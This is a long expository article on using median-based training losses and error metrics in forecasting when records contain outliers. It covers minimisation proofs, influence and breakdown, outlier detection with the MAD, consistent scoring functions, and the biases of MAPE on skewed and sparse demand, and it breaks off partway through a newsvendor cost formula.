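# Median-based losses and error metrics for forecasting from noisy data

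## Mean, median and the errors they minimise

Forecasting models learn from past records, some of which are false. A clerk may add a zero to a sales figure, a sensor may stick, or a database may hold a 0 for a day when nobody took a reading. Other records are correct but extreme, such as electricity demand on the coldest day in thirty years. A record far from the bulk of the data is an outlier, whether it is an error or a real event. Training and judging forecasts with median-based losses and error metrics limits how far outliers can shift the result. The more common methods use squared errors, and so rest on the mean, which outliers can shift without limit. The mean of a list of numbers is the value with the smallest average squared distance to them. The median, which is the middle number once the list is in order, is the value with the smallest average absolute distance.

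### Records, forecasts, losses and metrics

A record is one stored observation of the quantity being forecast, such as one day's sales in a shop, and it may differ from the true value. The forecaster uses the records available at some date, called the forecast origin, to predict the value some steps later. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the forecast as ŷ = g(X, θ), where X is all the information available at the origin, g is the model and θ stands for its parameters. The result is a single number, called a point forecast. Since the outcome is uncertain, it has a distribution of possible values, and a single number can give only one summary of that distribution, usually its mean or median.

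Forecast errors are used in both the training loss and the error metric. The training loss is a function of forecast and record, and the forecaster chooses θ to minimise its average over the training records. The error metric is used later to judge the finished forecasts, normally against records not used in training. Either can use the absolute error, which is the unsigned difference between forecast and record. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, demand is 8, and forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The squared error is 4 in both cases. Averaging these errors over many forecasts gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE). The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, is in the same units as the data.

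Loss and metric are separate choices, though people easily confuse them because the same formula can serve as both. Often the forecaster picks the loss, while a client, a competition or the custom of a journal fixes the metric. Hewamalage and colleagues describe research papers that compare methods by MAE after training only their own method on absolute error and every rival on squared error. This is unfair to the rivals, since part of the winner's lead comes from the loss. A mismatch can also be deliberate. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast unemployment with a neural network trained on the pinball loss, a tilted version of absolute error. They take the median as their point forecast and report its accuracy under both absolute and squared error. Reporting both, which lets readers decide which figure matters, is standard practice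 in the modelling literature, according to Hodson (2022) in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*.

### Two minimisation proofs

The effect of a loss is easiest to see in the simplest possible model, which forecasts the same constant c every time. Suppose there are n records y₁, …, yₙ. The average squared error of the constant is

Q(c) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)².

The derivative of the mean squared error, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)², with respect to c is −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c). Setting this to zero gives Σ yᵢ = nc, so c is the mean of the records. The second derivative is 2, which is positive, so the mean is the only minimiser. The distances from the mean to the records above it add up to the same total as the distances to the records below it, and a record twice as far away contributes twice as much to that total.

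For absolute error the function to minimise is

A(c) = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − c|.

Raise c by a small step d, too small to pass any record. Every record above c is now closer by d, and every record below is further away by d. The slope of A is therefore

(number of records below c − number of records above c) / n.

The slope of the average absolute error depends only on how many records lie above c and how many lie below, not on their distances from c. Raising c lowers the error while more records lie above c than below, and increases it once more lie below. The error is therefore smallest where the counts balance, which is at the median. With an odd number of distinct records, the median is the middle one, where the function has a kink and its slope jumps from negative to positive. With an even number, the slope is zero between the two middle records, so every value in that gap is equally good, and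 people conventionally quote the midpoint.

For the records 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the average absolute error from c has a slope of −1/5 at c = 11.5, where two records lie below c and three above. At c = 12.5, three lie below and two above, so the slope is +1/5. The error is smallest at the median, 12, where it averages 1.2. The mean is also 12 because the records are symmetric.

Both arguments also hold for a probability distribution, where the slope of the expected absolute error is the probability of an outcome below c minus the probability of one above it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, states the general result that the best point forecast is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under squared error and any median of it under absolute error. A model with inputs forecasts a different value for each situation instead of one constant. According to Rostami-Tabar,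 training such a model on MSE leads it to the conditional mean, which is the mean outcome expected given those inputs, and training on MAE leads it to the conditional median. When the distribution is skewed, the mean and median differ even if every record is correct. Choosing a loss therefore also means choosing what to forecast, and the metric should be a consistent score for that quantity, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states that quantity.

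### One mistyped record

If someone types the last of the five records as 140 instead of 14, the sum rises from 60 to 186 and the mean from 12 to 37.2. The median stays at 12 because two records still lie below it and two above.

| Constant forecast | MSE on the stored records | MAE on the stored records | MSE on the true values | MAE on the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (median) | 3,278.0 | 26.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
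| 37.2 (mean) | 2,643.0 | 41.1 | 637.0 | 25.2 |

On the stored records, a forecast of 37.2 has a lower squared error than a forecast of 12, although 37.2 is more than 23 units above every true value. A forecaster who used squared error for both training and evaluation on these five records would not detect the problem.

The median stayed the same here only because the false record was already above the middle and remained there. If the clerk had added the zero to the 10 instead, the stored records would be 11, 12, 13, 14 and 100, with a median of 13 and a mean of 30. A false record can move the median to a neighbouring record by changing how many records lie on each side, but its distance from the median makes no further difference.

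The same pattern appears in real data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, re-examined a 1905 sample on two sleeping drugs that many textbooks had used as an example of normally distributed data. The ten differences between the drugs range from 0.0 to 4.6, and the second largest is only 2.4. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. Leaving out the 4.6 lowers the mean to 1.24, while the median remains 1.30. However, nobody knows whether the 4.6 is an error, and the median would discount it just as heavily if it were a true response to the drug. Hampel conceded that robust methods, which small departures from the assumed model affect only slightly, do not suit every task. He gave an example that also applies to forecasting. Anyone who needs the expected value of a very uneven quantity such as income has to account for the extremes, because they contribute to that value.

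### Influence and breakdown

Influence measures how far one added record moves an estimate. If n records have mean m, adding a record y moves the mean by (y − m)/(n + 1), which is proportional to the distance of y from m. Adding 140 to the five clean records moves their mean by 21.3, and adding 1,400 moves it by 231.3. In both cases the median of the six records is 12.5, halfway between 12 and 13, and it would be the same for any added record above 13.

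Hampel's influence curve expresses the same idea for large samples. It is the shift in an estimate when a small share ε of records at the value x is mixed into a distribution, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For the mean, the influence is x − μ, where μ is the mean of the distribution, so it grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median, adding a share ε of records far above it moves it up until an extra ε/2 of the original probability lies below it. That distance is ε/(2f), where f is the density of the records at the median, so the influence is 1/(2f) for any x above the median and −1/(2f) for any x below. For normally distributed records, the size of the median's influence is 1.25 standard deviations. One false record in a thousand, lying ten standard deviations out, therefore shifts the mean by about 0.01 standard deviations and the median by about 0.00125. Records within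 1.25 standard deviations of the centre move the median more than the mean, which is why the median is less precise on clean normal data.

Influence concerns a single record or a very small share of them. The breakdown point is the smallest share of false records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one record is enough whatever the sample size, since a large enough typing error can move it anywhere. For the median, it takes half of the records. Two false records among the five can push the median to 14 at worst, which is still one of the true values. With three false records, say 10, 11, 120, 130 and 140, the middle record is false and can take any value. Some textbooks, such as *Robust estimators*, instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of records that can change without moving the estimate arbitrarily far, which gives 0 for the mean and close to one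 half for the median in large samples.

The median has a breakdown point of one half, but a smaller share of false records can still shift it. Suppose a share ε of the records is false and all of these lie far above the rest. The median of the whole set is then the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the correct records instead of their 0.5 quantile. If the correct records follow a normal distribution, 10% contamination moves the median up by 0.14 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32 and 40% by 0.97. These are upper limits however large the false values are, whereas the mean has no such limit at any of these shares. Compromises between the two include the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the records at each end before averaging and, as Hampel notes, breaks down once the outliers on one side exceed that share.

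### Three meanings of "median-based"

People use the phrase "median-based" for three different things, and a forecaster can do any one of them without the others.

A median forecast is a number that the outcome is as likely to fall above as below. Choosing to forecast the median doesn't determine the method, so the forecaster could, for example, fit a full distribution and take its median.

Training a model with absolute error steers its forecasts towards the median, but a forecaster may still use it to estimate the mean. When outcomes are symmetric around their centre, the mean and median are equal, and outliers affect the estimate of that value much less with absolute error than with squared error.

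The median absolute error (MdAE) summarises the errors of existing forecasts by taking the middle value of the sorted absolute errors. Current software, such as the time-series library aeon, includes it as a metric, but related metrics are older. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy (1992) compared ways of ranking forecasting methods across many series and judged the RMSE too unreliable for this. They recommended the median absolute percentage error for selecting the most accurate method. When only a few series were available, they preferred the median of each method's error relative to that of a random walk, which forecasts no change.

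The mistyped data illustrate the difference between training on absolute error and taking a median of errors. The forecast of 12 has absolute errors of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 128 against the stored records. Their mean, the MAE, is 26.4, and their median, the MdAE, is 1. The forecast that minimises the MAE resists outliers, but the MAE itself does not, because one false record can make it arbitrarily large. The MdAE does resist outliers, but the forecast that minimises it is in general neither the mean nor the median. The abbreviation MAD is ambiguous, since forecasters often use it for the mean absolute deviation, another name for the MAE, while in robust statistics it usually stands for the median absolute deviation from the median.

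### Where the ideas came from

Minimising absolute errors is an older method than minimising squared ones. In 1755 Christopher Maire and Roger Boscovich tried to work out how far the earth departs from a sphere, using five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. Each of the ten possible pairs of measurements gave a different answer. Harter (1974) recounts in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives* that averaging all ten gave a flattening of 1/255, and leaving out the two most discrepant pairs changed it to 1/195. Boscovich was satisfied with neither. In 1757 he proposed fitting a straight line through all the measurements so that the positive and negative errors cancelled and, subject to that, the sum of absolute errors was as small as possible. In 1760 he published a geometric method for finding the line, and got 1/248. His rule combines least absolute errors with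 the condition that defines the mean, which is that the errors cancel. Koenker and Bassett (1985), in *On Boscovich's Estimator*, quote the economist Edgeworth's description of the rule as a "remarkable hybrid" and work out its large-sample theory.

In a 1774 memoir, Pierre-Simon Laplace looked for the average of three observations of one quantity that would have the smallest expected absolute error. He found that it is the point the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, which is the median of the probability distribution for the true value. Stigler (1986) translated the memoir into English in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*.

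Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, and it soon displaced the older criterion of least absolute error. Portnoy (2018), in *The shock of the mean*, attributes this mainly to convenience. Known methods could solve the least-squares equations for several unknowns, while Laplace had offered no comparable way to minimise absolute errors. Gauss admitted in 1823 that Laplace's choice was "no less arbitrary than mine" and defended squares for their simplicity and generality. In 1809 he had objected more specifically that a least-absolute-error line passes exactly through a few observations, and the rest affect the fit only through the signs of their errors. Gauss apparently counted this against the method, but the same property limits the influence of a false record.

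Absolute-error methods regained favour only in the second half of the twentieth century, when linear programming made them easy to compute and statisticians had begun to ask how small departures from the normal distribution affect standard methods. John Tukey showed in 1960 that the mean is less precise than the median when only a tenth of the records come from a normal distribution with three times the spread. In 1964 Peter Huber developed a theory of the problem, using a model in which each record is good with probability 1 − ε and may take any value with probability ε. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's article the founding paper of the field. Hampel's own 1968 thesis introduced the breakdown point, which reached print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Hampel (2005) credited the inspiration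 to Joseph Hodges, who in 1967 had studied how many extreme values an estimate can tolerate. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, judge that the concept has been most successful for estimates of location, scale and regression.

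## Finding out what is wrong with the records

Whether a median-based method is worth using depends on why the records are wrong. The median limits the damage from large errors but does not help with small ones. It makes the forecast worse when the extreme values are real and the forecast has to allow for them.

### Errors, placeholders and real extremes

Some gross errors fall in either direction. Interference on a river gauge's transmitter, for example, may make the reported level jump up as often as down. Maples, Reichart and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection*, simulated errors of this kind and found that the mean and the median are both correct on average, even when most of the records are false. The mean becomes much less precise, however, so a median-based method helps. If one reading in ten carries an extra error with ten times the ordinary spread, the random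 error of the mean is about 2.4 times that of the median.

Gross errors that all go in one direction are harder to deal with than errors in both directions. If a till records some sales twice, the day's total will be too high, never too low. The mean and median of the daily totals will both be too high, so a median-based method reduces the error but does not remove it.

Placeholders for missing data are usually one-sided too. Suppose a shop's daily sales are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the database stores a 0 whenever the shop's file fails to arrive. If that happens on one day in five, the mean of the stored records is 80 and the median is 93.6. The median is closer to 100, but marking the zeros as missing brings both back to 100. Once more than half of the days are placeholders, the median is 0.

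Small unbiased errors, such as a stock count that is a few units off in either direction, don't require a median because they average out in the mean. The median is only 64% as efficient as the mean on normal data, a figure quoted in *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky* (2013), so it needs about 1.6 times as many records for the same precision. These errors matter more when the forecasts are scored against the same records.

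Using the median can do harm when the extreme values are real. Suppose electricity costs 50 per unit in 19 hours out of 20 and 1,000 in the other. The median price is 50 and the mean is 97.5, so a buyer who needs the same amount every hour and budgets with the median will have about half the money required. Holiday demand is easier to handle because the dates are known in advance. Holidays will have little effect on the forecasts of a model trained on absolute error unless it has a holiday input, which lets it learn a separate level for those days.

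Some real events also have lasting effects. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) distinguishes a brief surge in energy use on a cold night, which later forecasts should ignore, from the long shifts in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they should follow. A median of the last 28 days responds to both in the same way at first, and reaches a new level only when more than half of those days lie after the change. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar) considers several other strategies for interruptions such as the pandemic, including highly adaptable models, explicit terms for the interruption, and marking the period as missing or giving it less weight.

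### How far one-sided errors move the median

The quantile formula given earlier for the contaminated median follows from counting the records below it. Let F(m) be the share of correct records at or below a value m, and let ε again be the share of false records, all far above the rest. Only correct records lie below the false ones, so the share of all records at or below m is (1 − ε)F(m). The median of the stored records is the value at which this share equals one half:

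(1 − ε)F(m) = 1/2, so F(m) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

The stored median is therefore the 55.6% quantile of the correct records at 10% contamination and the 62.5% quantile at 20%. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) proves that no other placement of the false records can push the median higher. By the same argument, false records far below the correct ones pull the median down to their (1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)) quantile, which is how the placeholder zeros produced 93.6.

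The mean moves by εD, where D is the distance between the means of the correct and false records. The table compares the two for normally distributed records, in standard deviations of the correct records.

| Share of false records | Shift of the median | Shift of the mean, D = 3 | Shift of the mean, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
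| 20% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

The median's advantage over the mean depends on how far away the false records are. At 10% contamination with D = 1.4, the mean and the median both move by 0.14. If the false records are closer than that but still above the median, the mean moves less.

For skewed data, how far false records shift the median depends on the direction of the errors. If correct waiting times follow an exponential distribution and 20% of the records are false, the median rises by 42% when the false values are all far above it and falls by 32% when they are all zero.

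Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't reduce any of these shifts. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* shows why with an example in which correct records are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and false ones are spread evenly over a strip on either side. At 10% contamination, the stored records are spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. Correct records centred anywhere from −0.11 to 0.11 could have produced the same distribution, so even an infinite sample would not narrow the true median to less than that range.

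Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber's 1964 article with the result that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all equivariant location estimators, meaning those that shift by the same amount as the records when every record shifts equally. A forecaster who wants a smaller worst-case error therefore has to find out which records are false, and that takes information from outside the list of numbers.

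### Four checks, in order

A second source or a later revision is the best place to start, because it can show directly whether an extreme record is false. A forecaster can compare sales with invoices or stock movements, and a preliminary economic figure with the revised one. Grid operators in the United States calculate electricity demand as the power generated in their area minus net exports to their neighbours, so a forecaster can check both figures for errors that would carry over into demand.

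One confirmed error is a reason to look for others with the same cause. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) invent a sample of 20 measurements in which one is 17.64 and the rest are between 7.36 and 7.92. In their example, a wrong instrument setting produced the 17.64 and three other measurements that don't look unusual.

The next check is for repeated values, which often come from stuck sensors and placeholders. Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020) screened four years of demand records from 54 American grid areas in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*. They flagged 9,016 of about 1.85 million reported hours. Of these, 3,861 were the third or a later value in a run of identical ones, 863 were zero or negative, and only 170 were flagged for being at least ten times the area's median. A stuck meter usually repeats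 a plausible number, so a check based only on distance from the median would miss most such runs. The repeated-value rule also flagged a few hours that were probably correct, and it would be useless for slow-selling goods, where the same small numbers recur all the time. Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* documents how the same screening rules were applied to two collections of hourly demand data.

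Third, the forecaster should check whether the spikes recur with a known cause, by comparing their dates with those of holidays, promotions, heatwaves and outages. A peak that returns every December is unlikely to be a typing error. The US Energy Information Administration, which collects the demand records, is deliberately cautious about calling a peak false. It classes a value as anomalous only if it is missing, negative, zero or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the operator had previously reported. Ruggles and colleagues say the agency is cautious because rare peaks largely determine how much generating capacity a grid needs.

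Flagging records by their distance from the centre is worthwhile only as the last step, because distance cannot distinguish an error from a rare event.

### Why the usual distance check fails

The usual check flags records more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 article in which Leys and colleagues reported that the check was still common and called it problematic.

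In the earlier example of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 140, the mean is 37.2 and the standard deviation is 57.5. The false 140 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the check does not flag it. Statisticians call this masking, because the false record has pulled the mean towards itself and, more importantly, inflated the standard deviation.

A larger error would not be any easier to detect. Call each record's distance from the mean, in standard deviations, its z-score. The z-scores of n records add up to 0, and their squares add up to n − 1. If one record has the score z, the other n − 1 scores add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(n − 1). It follows that

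z² + z²/(n − 1) ≤ n − 1, and so |z| ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin note that a z-score cannot exceed 1.79 in a sample of five records or 2.85 in a sample of ten, so a cutoff of three cannot flag anything in a sample of ten or fewer. With five records, even 1,400,000 entered in place of 140 would score below 1.79.

A longer series solves this only if a small share of the records is false. When a fraction ε of the records has the same false value, that value lies at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, whatever the sample size. The limit is 3 standard deviations when 10% of the records have the false value, and 2 when 20% do.

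The remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the records from their median. In a normal distribution, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it comparable to a standard deviation. In the example, the median is 12 and the MAD is 1, so the scaled MAD is 1.4826. The record of 140 lies 86 scaled MADs from the median, and the other four records lie within 1.4 scaled MADs of it.

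Choosing the cutoff is a matter of judgement. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses 2.5, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend 3.5. In a long series, some correct records will exceed either cutoff by chance. If a year's 8,760 hourly values were normal and all correct, a cutoff of 3.5 would still flag about four of them. If false records have the same centre as the correct ones but five times the spread, a cutoff of three standard deviations of the correct records misses about 45% of the false ones.

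The MAD has weaknesses that matter for forecasting data:

- The factor 1.4826 assumes a normal distribution. For other symmetric distributions, *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives the factor as one divided by the 75% quantile of the standardised distribution. On skewed data, any cutoff that is the same on both sides flags many correct records in the long tail. Taking logarithms first often helps when all values are positive.
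- If more than half of the records are identical, the MAD is 0. For an item that sells on one day in four, every sale would then count as infinitely far from the median.
- A single median ignores the time of day and the season. Demand at 3 a.m. may be false although the same figure would be normal at noon. Ruggles and colleagues therefore compare each hour with an estimate built from a 48-hour moving median and the typical daily cycle.

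Rare real events get flagged as readily as errors. *Comparative performance of selected variability detection techniques in photometric time series* (2016) makes this point about stars whose brightness is almost constant except during occasional eclipses, which barely affect the MAD. In the best-known case, NASA staff processing satellite ozone readings for October 1983 noticed a large increase in the number flagged as implausibly low and investigated, as RealClimate (2017) recounts. The low values were real and came from the Antarctic ozone hole. A sudden rise in the number of flags therefore deserves investigation before anyone deletes the records.

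### Correcting the records or keeping them

Having flagged the suspicious records, the forecaster can correct or delete them, or keep them and train with a loss that limits their pull.

The main argument for correcting the records is that a robust loss leaves the one-sided shift in place. Correction also protects every later use of the data, including the model's inputs and any calculation that depends on the highest value. *Usable electricity usage data for the United States* gives an example from the cleaning of American demand records. If four false hourly values had been left in one region's data, the planning model would have designed a system able to deliver 60,000 megawatts instead of roughly 40,000. Training a demand forecast on absolute error would have left those four values in the data.

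An experiment on anomaly detection also favours clean data, though only indirectly. Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, trained a neural network to reconstruct water-quality measurements and flagged those it reconstructed badly. When trained on clean data, the network's flags scored 0.76 out of a perfect 1 with squared error and 0.77 with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With anomalies in 1.43% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.60. The Huber loss gave no protection here, possibly because these anomalies come in long stretches that a network can learn as a pattern. On credit-card data with 0.19% anomalies, the Huber loss did slightly better than squared error, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

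The argument for keeping the records is that cleaning them requires decisions that may be wrong. Deleting a real peak removes information that no loss function can restore, and it makes the series look less variable than it is. The values that replace deleted ones are also estimates. When Ruggles and colleagues hid plausible demand values and filled them in from neighbouring hours and other regions, the average error was 3.5%. A robust loss can be used without judging each record, and it also limits the influence of moderate errors that no cutoff would catch, but it discounts real extremes as well as errors.

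Iglewicz and Hoaglin encourage wider use of robust statistics. For analysts who stay with the mean, they advise correcting or leaving out clearly identified errors and keeping outliers whose cause remains unclear, even if they look wrong. Forecasters can combine the two approaches by correcting confirmed errors, marking placeholders as missing, and training on the remaining records with a robust loss if the target allows it. They should set the rules for excluding test records before seeing any forecasts, or they may delete the records they forecast worst. For borderline cases, Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest running the analysis with and without the doubtful records. If the two forecasts would lead to different decisions, it is worth going back to the source of those records.

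## Deciding whether the forecast should be a mean or a median

Some doubtful records usually remain even after a forecaster has corrected the confirmed errors and marked the placeholders. Using absolute error instead of squared error limits their effect, but it also changes what the forecast estimates, from the mean to the median. For symmetric outcomes, this only reduces precision somewhat. But sales, prices, waiting times and insurance claims usually have a long tail of high values, which puts the mean above the median. For such outcomes, the choice between them should depend on what the forecast is for.

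### Target functionals and consistent scores

A functional is a rule that assigns a number to a probability distribution, such as its mean, median or 90% quantile. The target functional is the one the forecaster must report. Gneiting argues that anyone who requests a point forecast should either name the target functional or disclose in advance how they will score the forecasts. Otherwise some forecasters will report means and others medians, and comparing their average errors will mean little.

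Let S(x, y) be the score of a forecast x when the outcome is y, with lower scores being better. The score is consistent for a functional if, for every distribution of the outcome Y and every forecast x,

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y),

where t is the value of the functional for that distribution. It is strictly consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected score. A functional is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score. The mean, the median and the other quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not, as Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, note in their guide for actuaries. A certain outcome of 0 and a certain outcome of 10 both have a variance of 0. If a strictly consistent score existed, stating 0 would be best in both cases, and so also for a coin toss between them, which has a variance of 25.

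Squared error is only one of many scores that are consistent for the mean. Gneiting restates a result that Leonard Savage published in 1971: under mild conditions, these scores are exactly the Bregman functions. Each of them is built from a convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never falls below its tangents:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − (y − x)φ′(x).

Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. If the outcome has mean m, the expected score of a forecast x exceeds that of m by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the height of φ above its tangent at x, measured at m, and it cannot be negative because φ is convex.

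The scores consistent for the median are the generalised piecewise linear functions, which in this case are multiples of |g(x) − g(y)|, where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and g is non-decreasing. Choosing g(x) = x gives absolute error. Choosing g(x) = log x gives the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome, which is also consistent for the median because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie above the forecast.

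These two results imply that no loss can target the mean of every distribution and also limit the pull of a false record. The slope of a Bregman function with respect to the forecast x is φ″(x)(x − y) for a record y, so each record pulls on x in proportion to its distance from the forecast, whatever the choice of φ. For a constant forecast, minimising the average of any strictly consistent score of this kind gives the mean of the records. With a score for the median, the slope depends on the forecast and on which side of it the record lies, but not on the distance between them.

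### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset to show how much a mismatch between forecast and score can distort a comparison. Each day's value is the square of a normal variable Z with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance is 0.20 times the previous day's value, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. The expected value on any day equals that day's σ², which averages 1 in the long run. The distribution is very skewed, and 68% of outcomes fall below their expected value.

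Three imaginary forecasters each issue 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows σ², the true mean, and forecasts it. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth, Mr Bayes, who knows what the statistician knows but issues whichever forecast is optimal for the score in use.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (divided by outcome) | Relative error (divided by forecast) |
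|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, who forecasts the true mean, because the mean is too high on most days. A constant forecast of 0 would have an average absolute error equal to the average outcome, which is about 1, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 does slightly better. The optimal forecast under absolute error is the median, 0.455σ², which lowers the average error to 0.86. The statistician's poor score comes from forecasting the mean instead of the median, not from a flaw in absolute error or the records.

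Kolassa (2020) drew the same conclusion in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. Even a forecaster who knows the outcome's distribution cannot name a best point forecast until someone has chosen the metric.

### Totals of skewed quantities

The difference between mean and median matters most when someone adds forecasts up. Suppose demand for an item is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The mean is then e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 1.65 times for σ = 1. If a hundred such items each have a median demand of 1, their medians sum to 100, but their expected total is about 165. If the items vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 22, so a total as low as 100 would almost never occur. A warehouse sized for the sum of the medians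 would therefore be far too small, even if every median forecast was correct.

The mean of a total is the sum of the items' means, whether or not the items are related, but the median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (Kolassa, 2022), a later commentary, gives an example of two items whose demands follow the same skewed gamma distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The two medians sum to 3.356. The median of total demand is 3.672 if the items are uncorrelated, 3.420 if they have a strong positive correlation and 3.828 if they have a strong negative one. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases.

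Retailers often want store forecasts to add up to regional ones, a requirement known as coherence. Kolassa concludes in a commentary that squared error is the appropriate metric for coherent point forecasts, unless the distributions are symmetric. The same problem arises when forecasts are added up over time. In *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models*, More (2022) describes sales forecasting for Amazon's devices and warns that adding up daily medians does not give a valid forecast of weekly sales.

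### Sparse demand

Many shops have items that sell on fewer than half of all days. Suppose demand for an item is 0 on 60% of days and 5 on the other 40%, which gives a mean of 2 and a median of 0. A forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 2.0, against 2.4 for a forecast of 2. Absolute error therefore favours the forecast of 0, which would leave the shelf empty if the shop stocked to the forecast. Squared error favours the forecast of 2, which has an expected squared error of 6, against 10 for the forecast of 0.

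*Error measures* gives the same warning for demand that follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts. In its three examples, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period, a flat forecast of zero minimises the MAE. The median of a Poisson distribution is 0 until the mean reaches 0.69. Dividing the MAE by a constant, such as mean demand, makes items easier to compare, but a forecast of zero still minimises it.

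Sparse demand can also remove the median's protection against false records. If the item sells five units on 55% of days instead of 40%, the median is 5 and the mean is 2.75. If the database then replaces one record in ten, at random, with a placeholder 0, the share of zeros rises from 45% to 50.5%. The median drops from 5 to 0, while the mean falls only to 2.48. The median is stable when many outcomes lie close to it, but this item never sells between one and four units. The influence formula given earlier, 1/(2f), likewise grows without limit as the density f at the median approaches zero.

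### Percentage errors

Businesses often judge forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each absolute error by the outcome. An error of two units therefore counts for more when demand is 4 than when it is 40. Gneiting shows that if the outcome has density f(y), the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. This reweighting shifts probability towards small values.

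For example, the six faces of a fair die have equal probability, but dividing by the outcome gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. These sum to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that, 1.225, at face 2, so the weighted median is 2. According to *Error measures*, a forecast of 2 has an expected MAPE of 52%, compared with 71% for the die's mean of 3.5.

For a lognormal quantity, the forecast that minimises the expected percentage error is e^(−σ²) times the median. With σ = 1, this is 37% of the median and 22% of the mean. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a lognormal series with a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5, for which the best forecast under MAPE is about 1. In Gneiting's simulation, values extremely close to zero are so common that any positive forecast has an infinite expected percentage error. Mr Bayes avoids larger errors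 by forecasting almost zero, which gives an error of 100% every day.

Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome has the opposite effect, because the reweighted density is then proportional to y·f(y). *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (2016) demonstrates both biases using analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods of combining the forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors if they always gave lower figures than the mean or median, and ranked better on relative errors if they gave higher figures.

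In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis proposes measuring error by the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. Minimising its square leads to the geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal quantity. This removes the extreme downward bias of the MAPE, but with σ = 1 a budget based on these forecasts would still fall 39% short.

An organisation that reports several metrics may be asking for incompatible forecasts. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including the RMSE and the MAPE. Gneiting says it is impossible to design estimates that minimise both.

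### Unequal costs of over- and under-forecasting

The median is the best order quantity when one unit too many costs as much as one unit too few. The costs are rarely equal in practice. In the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing demand, each unsold unit costs c_o and each unit of unmet demand costs c_u. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost of ordering a units when demand is D as

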